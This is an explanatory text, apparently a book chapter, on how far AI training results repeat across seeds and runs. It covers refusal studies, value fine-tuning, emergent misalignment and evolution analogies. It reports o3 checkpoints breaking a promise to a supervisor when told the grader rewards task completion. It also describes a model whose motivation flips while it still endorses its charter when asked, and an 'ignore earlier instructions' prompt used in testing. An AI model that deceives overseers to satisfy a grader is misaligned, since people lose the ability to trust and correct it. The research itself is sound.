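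Twenty responses still leave some noise. If a model's true non-refusal rate on a prompt is 50%, an estimate from 20 responses has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore seem to disagree a little. Chang and colleagues measured agreement with the correlation r between two models' non-refusal rates, which is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt and 0 if they are unrelated. They then removed the effect of the noise with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

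corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities, meaning how well each model's measured rates would correlate with a second set of measurements of the same model. To estimate a model's reliability, the team split its responses into two halves and correlated the rates from each half. If the halves correlate at h, the reliability of the full set is 2h/(1 + h), which is higher than h because 20 responses are less noisy than ten.

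In one batch of twelve models, those that shared a base model had a raw correlation of 0.930. Dividing by the reliability of about 0.945 to correct for noise gives 0.984, so most of their disagreement was noise. Models from different pretraining runs had a raw correlation of 0.767, which the correction raises only to about 0.81, so noise explains little of their disagreement.

### Same data, different failures

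The table shows averages across all 150 models. A "near-certain failure" is a prompt that a model refuses at most 10% of the time.

| What two models share | Corrected correlation | Near-certain failures of one model that are also near-certain for the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

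Pretraining again on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 data recipes.

Part of the 0.811 correlation arises because some prompts are harder than others for every model to refuse. Chang and colleagues removed much of this shared difficulty for 1,212 prompts that combined a limited number of parts in different ways. For each model, they estimated the average effect of each part and subtracted it, leaving the model's response to particular combinations. The gap in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and models that shared only data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

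The differences are distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. For each of the 75 base models, the team took the model from one round of post-training and looked for its closest match among the 75 models from the other round. The match came from the right pretraining run every time, and 98% of the time when the team used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The team had less success identifying data recipes, correctly matching 24 of 50 models from a pretraining run left out of the comparison.

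Reusing the seed does not reproduce the same model, because the hardware introduces randomness. Chang and colleagues tested the effect on refusal by pretraining one of the base models twice more from its own seed. Refusals by models built on the original and the two reruns correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a base model. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap, so a developer who wants the same refusals again has to keep the trained weights. Runs that shared only their initial weights, or only their data order, agreed no more closely than runs that shared neither.

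### Reproducing a rate and reproducing a pattern

Two training runs can reproduce the overall rate of refusal without reproducing the pattern, meaning which prompts the model refuses, and the reverse is also possible. For example, if model A fails to refuse four prompts 90%, 10%, 90% and 10% of the time, and model B fails 10%, 90%, 10% and 90% of the time, both fail half the time overall, but the correlation between their failure rates is −1. A third model with failure rates of 80%, 0%, 80% and 0% has a correlation of 1 with model A but fails only 40% of the time overall.

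The data had much more influence on the rate than on the pattern. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rate over all the prompts and attributed 49% of the variance between models to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are imprecise because they come from only 25 recipes. The 95% intervals run from 12% to 70% for the data recipe and from 16% to 59% for the pretraining run, so the study doesn't establish which of the two matters more for the rate.

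A developer might compare how often two data recipes lead to refusals by training one model on each. When Chang and colleagues simulated this with their own models, the comparison ranked the recipes wrongly 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe. The true error rate is probably a little higher, because each average included the model being tested. Single models are unreliable here because a model's average non-refusal rate typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by 3.44 percentage points, about as much as the recipes varied (a standard deviation of 3.5 points).

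Averaging three models from separate pretraining runs would reduce the error to 1.99 points. Repeating only the post-training would take far less compute, since it took about 30 GPU-hours per model, against about 745 for pretraining, but it would reduce the error less. Differences between pretraining runs accounted for a little over 60% of the variance between models trained on the same data, so even averaging an unlimited number of post-training runs from one base model would leave an error of about 2.7 points.

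### Limits of the evidence

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. It gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but when two authors checked a sample of responses by hand, they agreed with only about half of the non-refusals it had reported. Correcting for this lowers the average to 27.8%. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 21% to 36%, so the model from every run refused most of these prompts, though not reliably.

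The judge's mistakes could also have exaggerated the difference in patterns. Two models built on the same base model tend to give very similar responses, so WildGuard may make the same mistakes on both, making them seem to agree more than they do. To check this, the two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote them or how WildGuard had labelled them. By their labels, the correlation was 0.635 between models that shared a base model and 0.479 between models that shared only data. Both figures are low because they come from three responses per prompt and have no noise correction. The difference of 0.156 has a 95% interval of 0.036 to 0.294. With WildGuard's labels for the same responses, the difference was 0.203, so WildGuard may have exaggerated the effect but probably did not create it. However, the four models came from only two pretraining runs,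 and the interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of runs.

All the base models came from one family and went through one kind of post-training. For one data recipe, the team replaced the safety examples with others from public sources, and the gap between sharing a pretraining run and sharing only data hardly changed (0.178, against 0.175 before). The gap was slightly larger in models with 150 million and 300 million weights than in those with 1 billion, but three small sizes are too few to show a trend. Nobody has done the experiment on models as large as those companies deploy. It would be expensive, since each of the ten 7-billion-weight models that Madaan's team pretrained took about 15,000 GPU-hours, according to Chang and colleagues.

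A frontier model that refuses nearly every harmful request would have far fewer failures to compare. Those failures might vary as much from run to run as they do in small models, or they might occur only on a few prompts that are hard for any model. The small-model results fit either possibility.

### When later training weakens refusal

Customers often fine-tune a finished model, which can weaken its refusals even when the new examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable this effect is. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on two ordinary sets of instructions, using five random seeds for each combination. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests.

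The models complied with more of these requests after fine-tuning in every case, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. The 1-billion-weight model varied most, complying with 73% to 82% of the requests after the same training. Some of that spread comes from random sampling of the responses. The content of the training examples mattered more than the seed. Refusal weakened much less when Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own.

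*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports smaller seed effects in an 8-billion-weight model fine-tuned for safety. The researchers used two seeds for each of three training recipes. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe responses differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the rate of refusing harmless requests by up to 8. Large changes to the training data had much bigger effects than the seed. With only two seeds per recipe, the true spread could easily be wider. Like Fraser and colleagues, the researchers compared rates rather than patterns of responses.

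Two models can also refuse equally often after one stage of training and then respond differently to the next stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion weights. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for 500 million more tokens, about 1% of what it had already seen. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got safety text, made up of harmful scenarios and unsafe draft replies with critiques and revisions. All six copies then went through identical post-training. They were not reruns, since their data differed on purpose.

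After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text and safety-text models' refusal rates on harmful requests differed by only about a percentage point. A round of DPO that rewarded helpfulness then reduced refusal as a side effect, by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 in the safety-text model. These are averages over three post-training seeds, whose results differed by less than about a point. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also reduced refusal more in the web-text model (16.9 points) than in the safety-text model (6.1 points), although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

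The order of the training text mattered too. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety and web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of prompts, DPO reduced refusal by about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first.

This is like population A in the programming experiment, where the chance of success jumped at generation 39 while the best score stayed the same. A test of current behaviour can miss a difference in what a model will do after more training. But the protection fell from 9.1 points when safety text made up 1% of earlier training to about 0.5 points when it made up roughly 0.01%. The safety-text model also refused more harmless requests.

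### What a safety test of one model shows

When a company deploys the same model it tested, differences between pretraining runs are no reason to doubt the test result. Every copy has the same weights, so the result applies to all of them, apart from randomness in individual responses.

The result is weaker evidence about the recipe. If a typical model lies 3.44 points from its recipe's average, the difference between two single models has a standard error of about 4.9 points. Two recipes would have to differ by nearly 10 points on WildGuard's scale for a comparison of one model from each to detect the difference at the usual 95% level. If a developer compares one model trained with a new data filter to one trained without it and reports that the filter reduced failures by 5 points, the difference may only be chance variation between the two pretraining runs.

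Rankings of attacks carry over between models even less. Chang and colleagues sorted some of their prompts into 91 methods of attack. When two models shared the same base, the same method worked best on both in 67% of pairs. When the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, this fell to 27%. A defence built around the most effective attack on one model could therefore target the wrong attack for its successor.

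If a developer reruns only the post-training, her list of the old model's near-certain failures should include about 75% of the new model's near-certain failures. If she pretrains again on the same data, the list should include about 61%, so she will have more testing to repeat. In both cases, she will have to search for the failures that aren't on the list.

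## Fine-tuning toward a value with several seeds

In the 150-model refusal study, models built on the same base model failed on nearly the same prompts. A developer who keeps her base model therefore avoids a large source of variation and has to repeat only the later training. Chance still affects the result through the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, through the responses the model samples. Many studies also use LoRA, a method that saves computation by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of added ones, some of which start at random values.

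Researchers who repeat this kind of training often do only three runs. Large, intended changes have generally appeared in every run, while side effects have varied much more in size.

### Shifting a model's political opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They reworded each training question in 25 ways and attached one group's majority answer or the other's, in eleven proportions from 0% to 100%. After training, they counted the questions on which the model gave each group's answer (n₁ and n₂) and calculated an agreement score:

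agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model sides with the two groups equally often, and 1 means it always sides with the first.

The team trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, using five methods. All five began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and four then added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

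The models usually ended up more one-sided than their fine-tuning data. One Llama model had a final agreement score of 0.72 when 60% of the examples were Democratic and 0.26 when 40% were.

For the party questions, Liu and colleagues ran everything with three seeds, which changed the order of the examples, the starting weights of LoRA and the answers sampled during GRPO. At each of the eleven proportions they took the standard deviation s of the three scores, then combined the eleven values into one typical spread:

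spread = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₁²) / 11]

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

These spreads are small compared with the effect of the data, which moved Llama's score from 0.00 to 0.99 after SFT, but they can still matter to a designer with a precise target. If she wants a score between 0.45 and 0.55 and her runs are normally distributed around 0.5, nearly all of them would land in that range with a spread of 0.012, but only about half would with a spread of 0.076.

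No method was the most repeatable in every model. GRPO followed by DPO had the lowest spread in Qwen and the highest in OLMo, so a designer who measured repeatability on one model could easily be wrong about another. The figures are also less certain than 33 runs per cell would suggest, because in the multi-stage methods all eleven final models for a given seed started from the same earlier checkpoint.

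A more serious problem is that the models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers. When Liu and colleagues tested the models with the answer options in reverse order, more Democratic training examples usually made the models choose fewer Democratic answers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect of training, by up to 0.60 of the score's range with some methods. A designer who tested three seeds only in the training layout would have concluded that all three had learned an opinion.

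### Correcting a preference that is already there

The model's starting point can matter more than the seed. Liu and colleagues took eleven Llama checkpoints whose scores ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic, and retrained each one at each of the eleven proportions.

A second round of SFT could bring any of the models to 0.5, using a mixture of between 40% and 60% Democratic examples. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. To reach 0.5 with DPO, a model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. When the training included GRPO, some models could not reach 0.5 with any mixture. This may be because GRPO learns from differences in reward between a model's own answers, and there are no differences when a model always gives the same answer.

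Models that ended at the same score could also have different training histories. Some were neutral after both the first and second stages of training. When a prompt told these models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other side's answer, 58% of the answers it targeted switched. The figure was 5% to 7% for models that had started with a clear party preference and become neutral later.

When the second stage had reversed a model's preference, the original preference was often easy to restore. Scaling down the weight changes from that stage switched 48% to 59% of answers, compared with at most 1% in models that had kept the same preference throughout. These figures are averages over groups of Llama checkpoints, so they don't show how much results from a single training history would vary between seeds. But they agree with Lu and colleagues' finding on refusal that models with matching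 scores can respond differently to further changes.

### A side effect that differed between seeds

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a Qwen model on 519 examples to write short, plain Korean without lists. Three runs, which differed in the order of the examples and LoRA's starting weights, all produced the intended change. The median response length fell from at least 1,329 characters to 152, 74 and 118.

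Han also tested something the training did not target. The test had 8,139 social questions that the accompanying text did not contain enough information to answer, so the right response was "unknown". The original model answered 18.6% of them anyway, and about 86% of those answers fitted a stereotype. If A is the share of questions the model answers and L is the share of those answers that are stereotyped, the overall rate of stereotyped answers is S = A × L, or about 16%. A change in S splits exactly into two parts:

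ΔS = L₀ΔA + A₁ΔL

where 0 marks the value before training and 1 the value after. In the first run, A rose by 1.34 percentage points. That added 0.86 × 1.34, or about 1.15 points, to S, while the change in L added only 0.09. The model gave more stereotyped answers mainly because it answered more often.

Stereotyped answers rose in all three runs, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points, so the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest. Many of the questions share the same wording, and once Han allowed for this, only the first run's increase was clearly different from zero. Testing one model twice in the same session changed its result by only 0.013 points, so measurement noise doesn't explain the differences between runs.

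To test whether the new style was responsible, Han trained the model on the same prompts with other kinds of answers, again using three seeds for each. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of ambiguous questions the model answered.

| Answers used in training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in the short, plain style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 |
| Original long answers | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
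| Original answers, cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 |
| Short answers that kept doubts and questions | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 |

The difference between the first two rows is much better established than the effect in the first row alone. If each run counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the average effect of the plain style is roughly −0.3 to 2.0 points, which includes zero. The interval for the gap between the two rows is roughly 1.3 to 3.4 points. So the content of the training answers made a difference, not just the fact of fine-tuning.

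In the last row, the model became less cautious with seed 2 and more cautious with seed 3, so a researcher who ran only one of them could have reported either effect. The results in this row span 4.2 points, compared with 0.2 for the original long answers, even though the model, prompts and training recipe were the same. The spread across seeds for one set of examples may therefore be useless for predicting the spread for another.

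Training the model directly to abstain had a much larger effect. After Han did this with DPO in a later stage, the rate of stereotyped answers was about 9 points below the original model's. That drop is more than ten times the difference between the three style seeds, but it comes from one run.

### A motivation that a few examples can reverse

Changing the training data can affect the result more than changing the seed, even when most of the data stays the same. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tried to give models a motivation through midtraining. In this stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, a model reads large amounts of specially written text. The model's job was to assign crews to trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest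 crew.

The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew, so the examples favoured neither motivation. They then tested the models on cases where the two conflicted. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time when first trained on the charter documents, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time when first trained on the profit documents.

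Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. In conversation the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a designer who checked its motivation by asking about it would have missed the change.

Most of these results come from one run per condition. Baines and colleagues repeated the final fine-tuning with several versions of a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, but they show the results only in a chart and don't give a number for the spread. Their control models give a rough idea of it. Each control was trained on unrelated text instead of documents about dispatchers, and only the amount of text differed, so the controls should have behaved much alike after the same neutral fine-tuning. Four controls based on Gemma 3 27B chose the charter's crew 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, with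 no trend as the amount of text grew.

That 17-point range is too large to be noise from the test, which involved 3,000 decisions per model, but ordinary variation between runs may account for much of it. With the largest amount of midtraining, the charter and profit versions of this model scored 75% and 12%, a gap that such variation is unlikely to explain. With the smallest amount, the charter version scored 48% and its control 40%. An 8-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that this amount had any effect.

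The same caution applies to results on rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. In another experiment, the examples all followed the charter but together illustrated only five of its seven clauses. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The first gain is probably real, but confirming the second would take more runs.

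### Honesty that depends on what the model expects

A run can also appear to hit its target when the model behaves as the designer wants, but for a reason she did not intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. A model that acts to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that acts on its developers' intentions, as long as the grader and the developers favor the same behavior.

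To separate them, the team fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

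The researchers applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The error bars on these results come from about 300 responses per condition, so they don't include differences between fine-tuning runs. The late checkpoint's 78-point gap would probably remain even if runs varied a good deal. The early checkpoint's 16-point gap is about as large as the range among the dispatcher controls, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

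A larger coding experiment gives some reassurance about the trend. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 models from each of four checkpoints, one for every combination of three coding habits (such as single or double quotation marks), six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 tests, the tendency to side with the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one against all three rival authorities. These models are not reruns, because each was fine-tuned on different documents, but a trend produced by one unlucky fine-tune would be unlikely to appear against every rival.

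### Bad behaviour that spreads

Some unwanted dispositions return with little training toward them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a safety-trained model fine-tuned to write insecure code could give harmful answers to unrelated prompts, even harmless ones like "I am bored". Later researchers produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning on risky financial advice and bad medical advice.

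Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to train a model on such data without the wider damage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice several times, varying how the step size changed during training. In some runs it fell smoothly, and in others it rose and fell in cycles or restarted from a high value. These runs tested sensitivity to the training schedule, not to the seed.

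A successful alternative would have learned the financial advice at least as well as another run while behaving better elsewhere. The team therefore searched for pairs in which the run with the lower training loss had the better score for alignment or harmlessness, and recorded the largest gap. On the 24 questions from the earlier work, the largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100. The largest of many noisy differences tends to be big by chance, especially with few questions. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points.

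Lower training loss also generally went with more misalignment. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the schedules yielded no meaningful alternative, and that the runs may have ended in different valleys of the loss landscape that all lead to the same problem. Soligo and colleagues, whose work they cite, had found that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and easier for training to reach than one confined to the narrow task. This would explain why changing the schedule did not help, although Zhang's team tried the schedules with only one model and one dataset.

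The effect is much more sensitive to the data. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from Stack Exchange, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. The format of the test also mattered, since the 24 original questions nearly always drew the worst answers when asked in their raw format.

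The damage is also uneven across questions: the same fine-tuned model could score 73 for harmlessness on one and 99 on another. The researchers could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores from the model's internal activity on each question *before* the fine-tuning. Part of the pattern was therefore already present in the starting model, so a designer who reran only the fine-tuning should expect some of the same weak spots to return.

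### How much three or five runs can support

Even five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of almost half. But researchers who repeat a fine-tune often ask easier questions, such as whether the average effect is positive or how much runs differ. The table shows what they can learn about these questions from a given number of independent runs, assuming the results are normally distributed.

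| Runs | Chance that all move in the same direction if the direction is random | 95% margin for the average, in standard deviations | Range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | ±2.5 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 6% | ±1.2 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.2% | ±0.7 | 0.7 to 1.8 |

Agreement in direction among three seeds is therefore weak evidence by itself. In Han's plain-style runs, the change in the answer rate had a standard deviation of 0.46 points across the three seeds, but the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.9 points. For this reason, Han reports the range of the three results instead of using their spread to estimate how much runs vary in general.

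Comparisons between two kinds of training have a similar limit. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, all equally likely if the kind of training makes no difference. In 2 of those 20 divisions, every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other. A two-sided test based only on ranks therefore can't give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs per group, however wide the gap. With four runs per group, the minimum falls to 2/70, or about 0.03.

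Three to five seeds are enough to detect an effect that is several times larger than the variation between runs, such as the influence of the training mixture on political opinions. They are too few to show that a recipe reliably instils a value, if reliably means in 19 runs out of 20. Extra seeds may also be less useful than varied tests. Reversing the options revealed that Liu's models had learned to prefer option numbers, which three more seeds tested in the original layout would not have shown.

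### When a run misses its target

A developer whose model fails its safety tests can go back to the saved base model and train it again. This starts like a replay, but a replay changes only the chance events, and she has good reason to change the training too, because the first version failed. If the next version passes, she will not know whether the new training was better or the run was luckier unless she also repeats the old training for comparison.

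Repeated attempts also make the tests less trustworthy. Suppose a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests. If a developer trains up to five flawed versions and stops when one passes, her chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. She can reduce this risk by holding back some tests until she has chosen a version to release.

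## Whether human evolution shows that AI values cannot be reproduced

Human evolution happened once, and nobody can rerun it because there are no preserved ancestral populations to start from. Yet much of the argument about whether developers can give AI systems the values they want relies on it.

The best-known case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone. They set out the part about human evolution in *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like Gould, they believe a different history would probably have had a different result, but they apply this idea to kindness.

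### How kindness arose

People often wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this reaction began with early humans' need to predict who was an ally and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but early humans could use their own similar brains as templates by imagining being the other person. This imagining was not fully separate from their own feelings, so another person's pain hurt them a little.

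General goodwill came from a second shortcut. Human ancestors needed allies, mates and relatives before they were clever enough to calculate whom to help, so they evolved feelings instead, and these feelings merged. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were better at mathematics when they began to live in large groups. These aliens might have evolved exact instincts about kin, caring by one amount for someone who shares 50% of their genes and by another for someone who shares 12.5%.

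Such aliens would help others only as far as Hamilton's rule predicts. If helping gave the recipient a benefit of 10, they would give up as much as 5 for a sibling, 1.25 for a cousin, and nothing for a stranger. The Lausanne robots evolved altruism wherever relatedness was high enough, so this narrow kind of helping may be common. But it would give humans little reason to expect help from a machine that is not related to them.

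Culture then shaped human values further. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christianity with a role in ending most slavery, because it taught that God had made all human beings. The same belief led Christians to send out missionaries, who helped spread it. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to think that people could have reached the idea of equal moral worth by another route, but they think the history was more fragile than that. They also think these events had their effects only because of how human brains react to them, so developers can't simply "raise the AI like a child".

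An AI has none of this history. It doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a template, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting empathy from it to expecting a robot arm to contain blood. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think an AI trained on artificial tasks and text prediction is much less likely to care than an alien species is.

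The last step of the argument is that engineers want "repeatable, predictable, intended results", so the wide variation in human values would be a bad sign if someone had been using evolution to produce particular ones. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the problem is impossible in theory. They expect that many decades of work and unlimited retries would make it more solvable, but they think developers have neither.

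### What one history can establish

The story about the wince is a guess, and it was presented as oversimplified. Even if it is right, knowing how a trait arose does not tell us how many other routes lead to it. Lenski's bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate through a long series of particular mutations, but under a different feeding schedule, bacteria evolved it in weeks. Kindness could be rare, or it could arise by several routes, as flight did when it evolved separately in birds, bats and insects.

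Human evolution produced kindness in the one run we can observe, which gives an exact 95% interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true rate. The evidence is weaker than even this interval implies, because the run is not a random sample. A species without kindness would be less likely to ask how often kindness evolves. The 1% figure is therefore a judgement based on almost no data, as a 60% figure would be.

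This uncertainty doesn't help a developer much. To claim that her method rarely fails, she needs evidence, and human evolution can't provide it. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case when they ask for evidence of reliability than when they suggest that kindness is rare.

### Whether a human lifetime is the closer comparison

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to treating evolution as a model of AI training at all. He describes one generation of animals that together go through many billions of steps of learning, then die and lose everything they learned. Evolution only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits in the next generation.

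On this view, evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through a way of learning and a set of built-in rewards. Each person's values then grew out of these and their experiences. Gradient training changes the network at every step, which is much closer to how learning changes a brain than to how evolution works. Pope thinks values are more predictable when we look at how individuals learn them. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without any. There are also billions of people to learn from, whereas humans evolved only once.

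Pope's distinction weakens another argument in the book. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that training does not instil the goal it selects for. But ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could value it more than others did, and selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts such as honesty from text, and later training can act on these concepts.

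Pope seems right that learning is the closer comparison, but the billions of people in his argument are not independent tests, because they all have nearly the same genome, and with it the same kind of brain and built-in rewards. They are like networks fine-tuned from one set of pretrained weights. If those networks turn out alike, that shows what tends to happen from that start and very little about any other. A baby finds company rewarding before it has learned anything, but a new network has no such preference unless the training supplies it. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore accept most of Pope's account and say that humans were lucky to get a brain that learns kindness easily.

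The point about human disagreement has a similar flaw. People differ in their genes, families and countries, so most of the differences in their values are not differences between reruns from the same start. Identical twins raised together are closer to parallel reruns, and we would expect their values to differ less than those of two strangers.

### Choosing what to reward

People also can't control what their brains reward, which sometimes includes cruelty or cheating, while developers can control what a model is rewarded for. The essay *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes breeding as a comparison that includes this control. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and what environment they live in, as a developer decides what a model reads and which responses earn a reward.

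Dogs are the main example. Compared with wolves, they have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and people bred most of the exceptions for aggression. Gradient training should be even more precise, because a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear, while training adjusts every weight in response to each example. A language model can also describe in detail what humans want from a companion, a concept that no dog's genome contains.

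The essay also gives reasons for caution. A model can understand what its developers want without being motivated by it. And a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it could decide to replace humans with better owners.

A more basic difficulty is that breeders also get whatever comes with the traits they select. People chose pugs for their flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. In the token market, selection for short answers destroyed accuracy, and Liu's political models partly learned option numbers instead of opinions. Developers have a great deal of influence over an AI's values through the reward they choose, but the result depends on what else would have earned the same reward. Dog breeders could also see most of their mistakes and try again with the next litter. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers will get that chance with the most capable AI systems.

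### High and low path dependence

These comparisons don't settle how much the details of a training run matter. AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger addressed this question in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), where they defined path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training.

An agent might learn a video game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so the rules "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same score. If path dependence is high, the agent may keep whichever rule it learns first, because that rule already earns the reward and leaves little pressure to learn the other. If path dependence is low, training ends with the rule it favours overall, perhaps the simpler one, even if the agent followed the other rule at first.

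| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| How to predict a model's goals | Follow what it learns, and in what order | Ask which goal that fits the data is simplest, or otherwise favoured |
| A check halfway through training | Probably still holds at the end | Late changes may overturn it |
| An early intervention | Can settle the outcome | Later training probably undoes it |
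| Two companies with slightly different recipes | May get different goals | Probably get the same goal |

High path dependence therefore makes training easier to steer but its results less consistent. Hebbar and Hubinger did not claim to know which column describes real training. They also separated two questions that the table combines: whether the finished model can be predicted from the model halfway through training, and whether one finished model can be predicted from another produced by a similar run. They were not sure that the two answers tend to be opposite. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger says that both could be yes.

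In that talk, Hubinger cites evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cites the BERT reruns and the fact that reinforcement learning often succeeds in one run and fails in the next. For low path dependence, he cites *grokking*, in which a network performs badly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then suddenly learns the exact rule. He also cites research in which gradient training tended to favour the same solutions as drawing random weights until some worked. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

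Later results are also mixed. Early in pretraining, every rerun of one small language model predicted the wrong name, an error that the original model later outgrew. Image classifiers, by contrast, could settle into one valley of the loss landscape very early in training. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) describes a direct test in which physicists trained networks on three simple tasks so that some grokked and others improved steadily. The networks learned the same features but encoded them differently, so whether they learned the same thing depends on the level of description.

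High path dependence does not always favour early intervention, either. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, safety text protected refusal better when it came last.

One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggested that some training processes may be highly path-dependent and others not, and that a developer may be able to choose between them. Another expected most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come from feedback, where a model's behaviour affects its later training data. This happens in reinforcement learning, as in the lever game, but not when a model learns to predict a fixed collection of text. The political-opinion experiment gives this idea mixed support, since adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning made results differ more between seeds in two of the models and less in the third.

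### Chance variation and deliberate changes

Another exchange under the post was about what counts as path dependence. One commenter was ready to bet that most current designs have basically none, because researchers can usually replicate each other's results. A second replied with a small experiment in which a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, learned to separate two groups of points. Training with a penalty on large weights produced a different boundary between the groups than training without it. Applying the penalty for only about the first 100 steps produced a third boundary, which was still there after at least 5,000 steps of training without it.

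So a simple intervention can change an outcome that appears from nearly every random start. The second commenter imagined a result that appears in only one random start out of 10¹⁵, which is too rare to find by luck. Selecting it takes about 50 bits of information, since each bit halves the possibilities and 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. But a small deliberate change, such as the temporary penalty, could supply all 50 bits at once.

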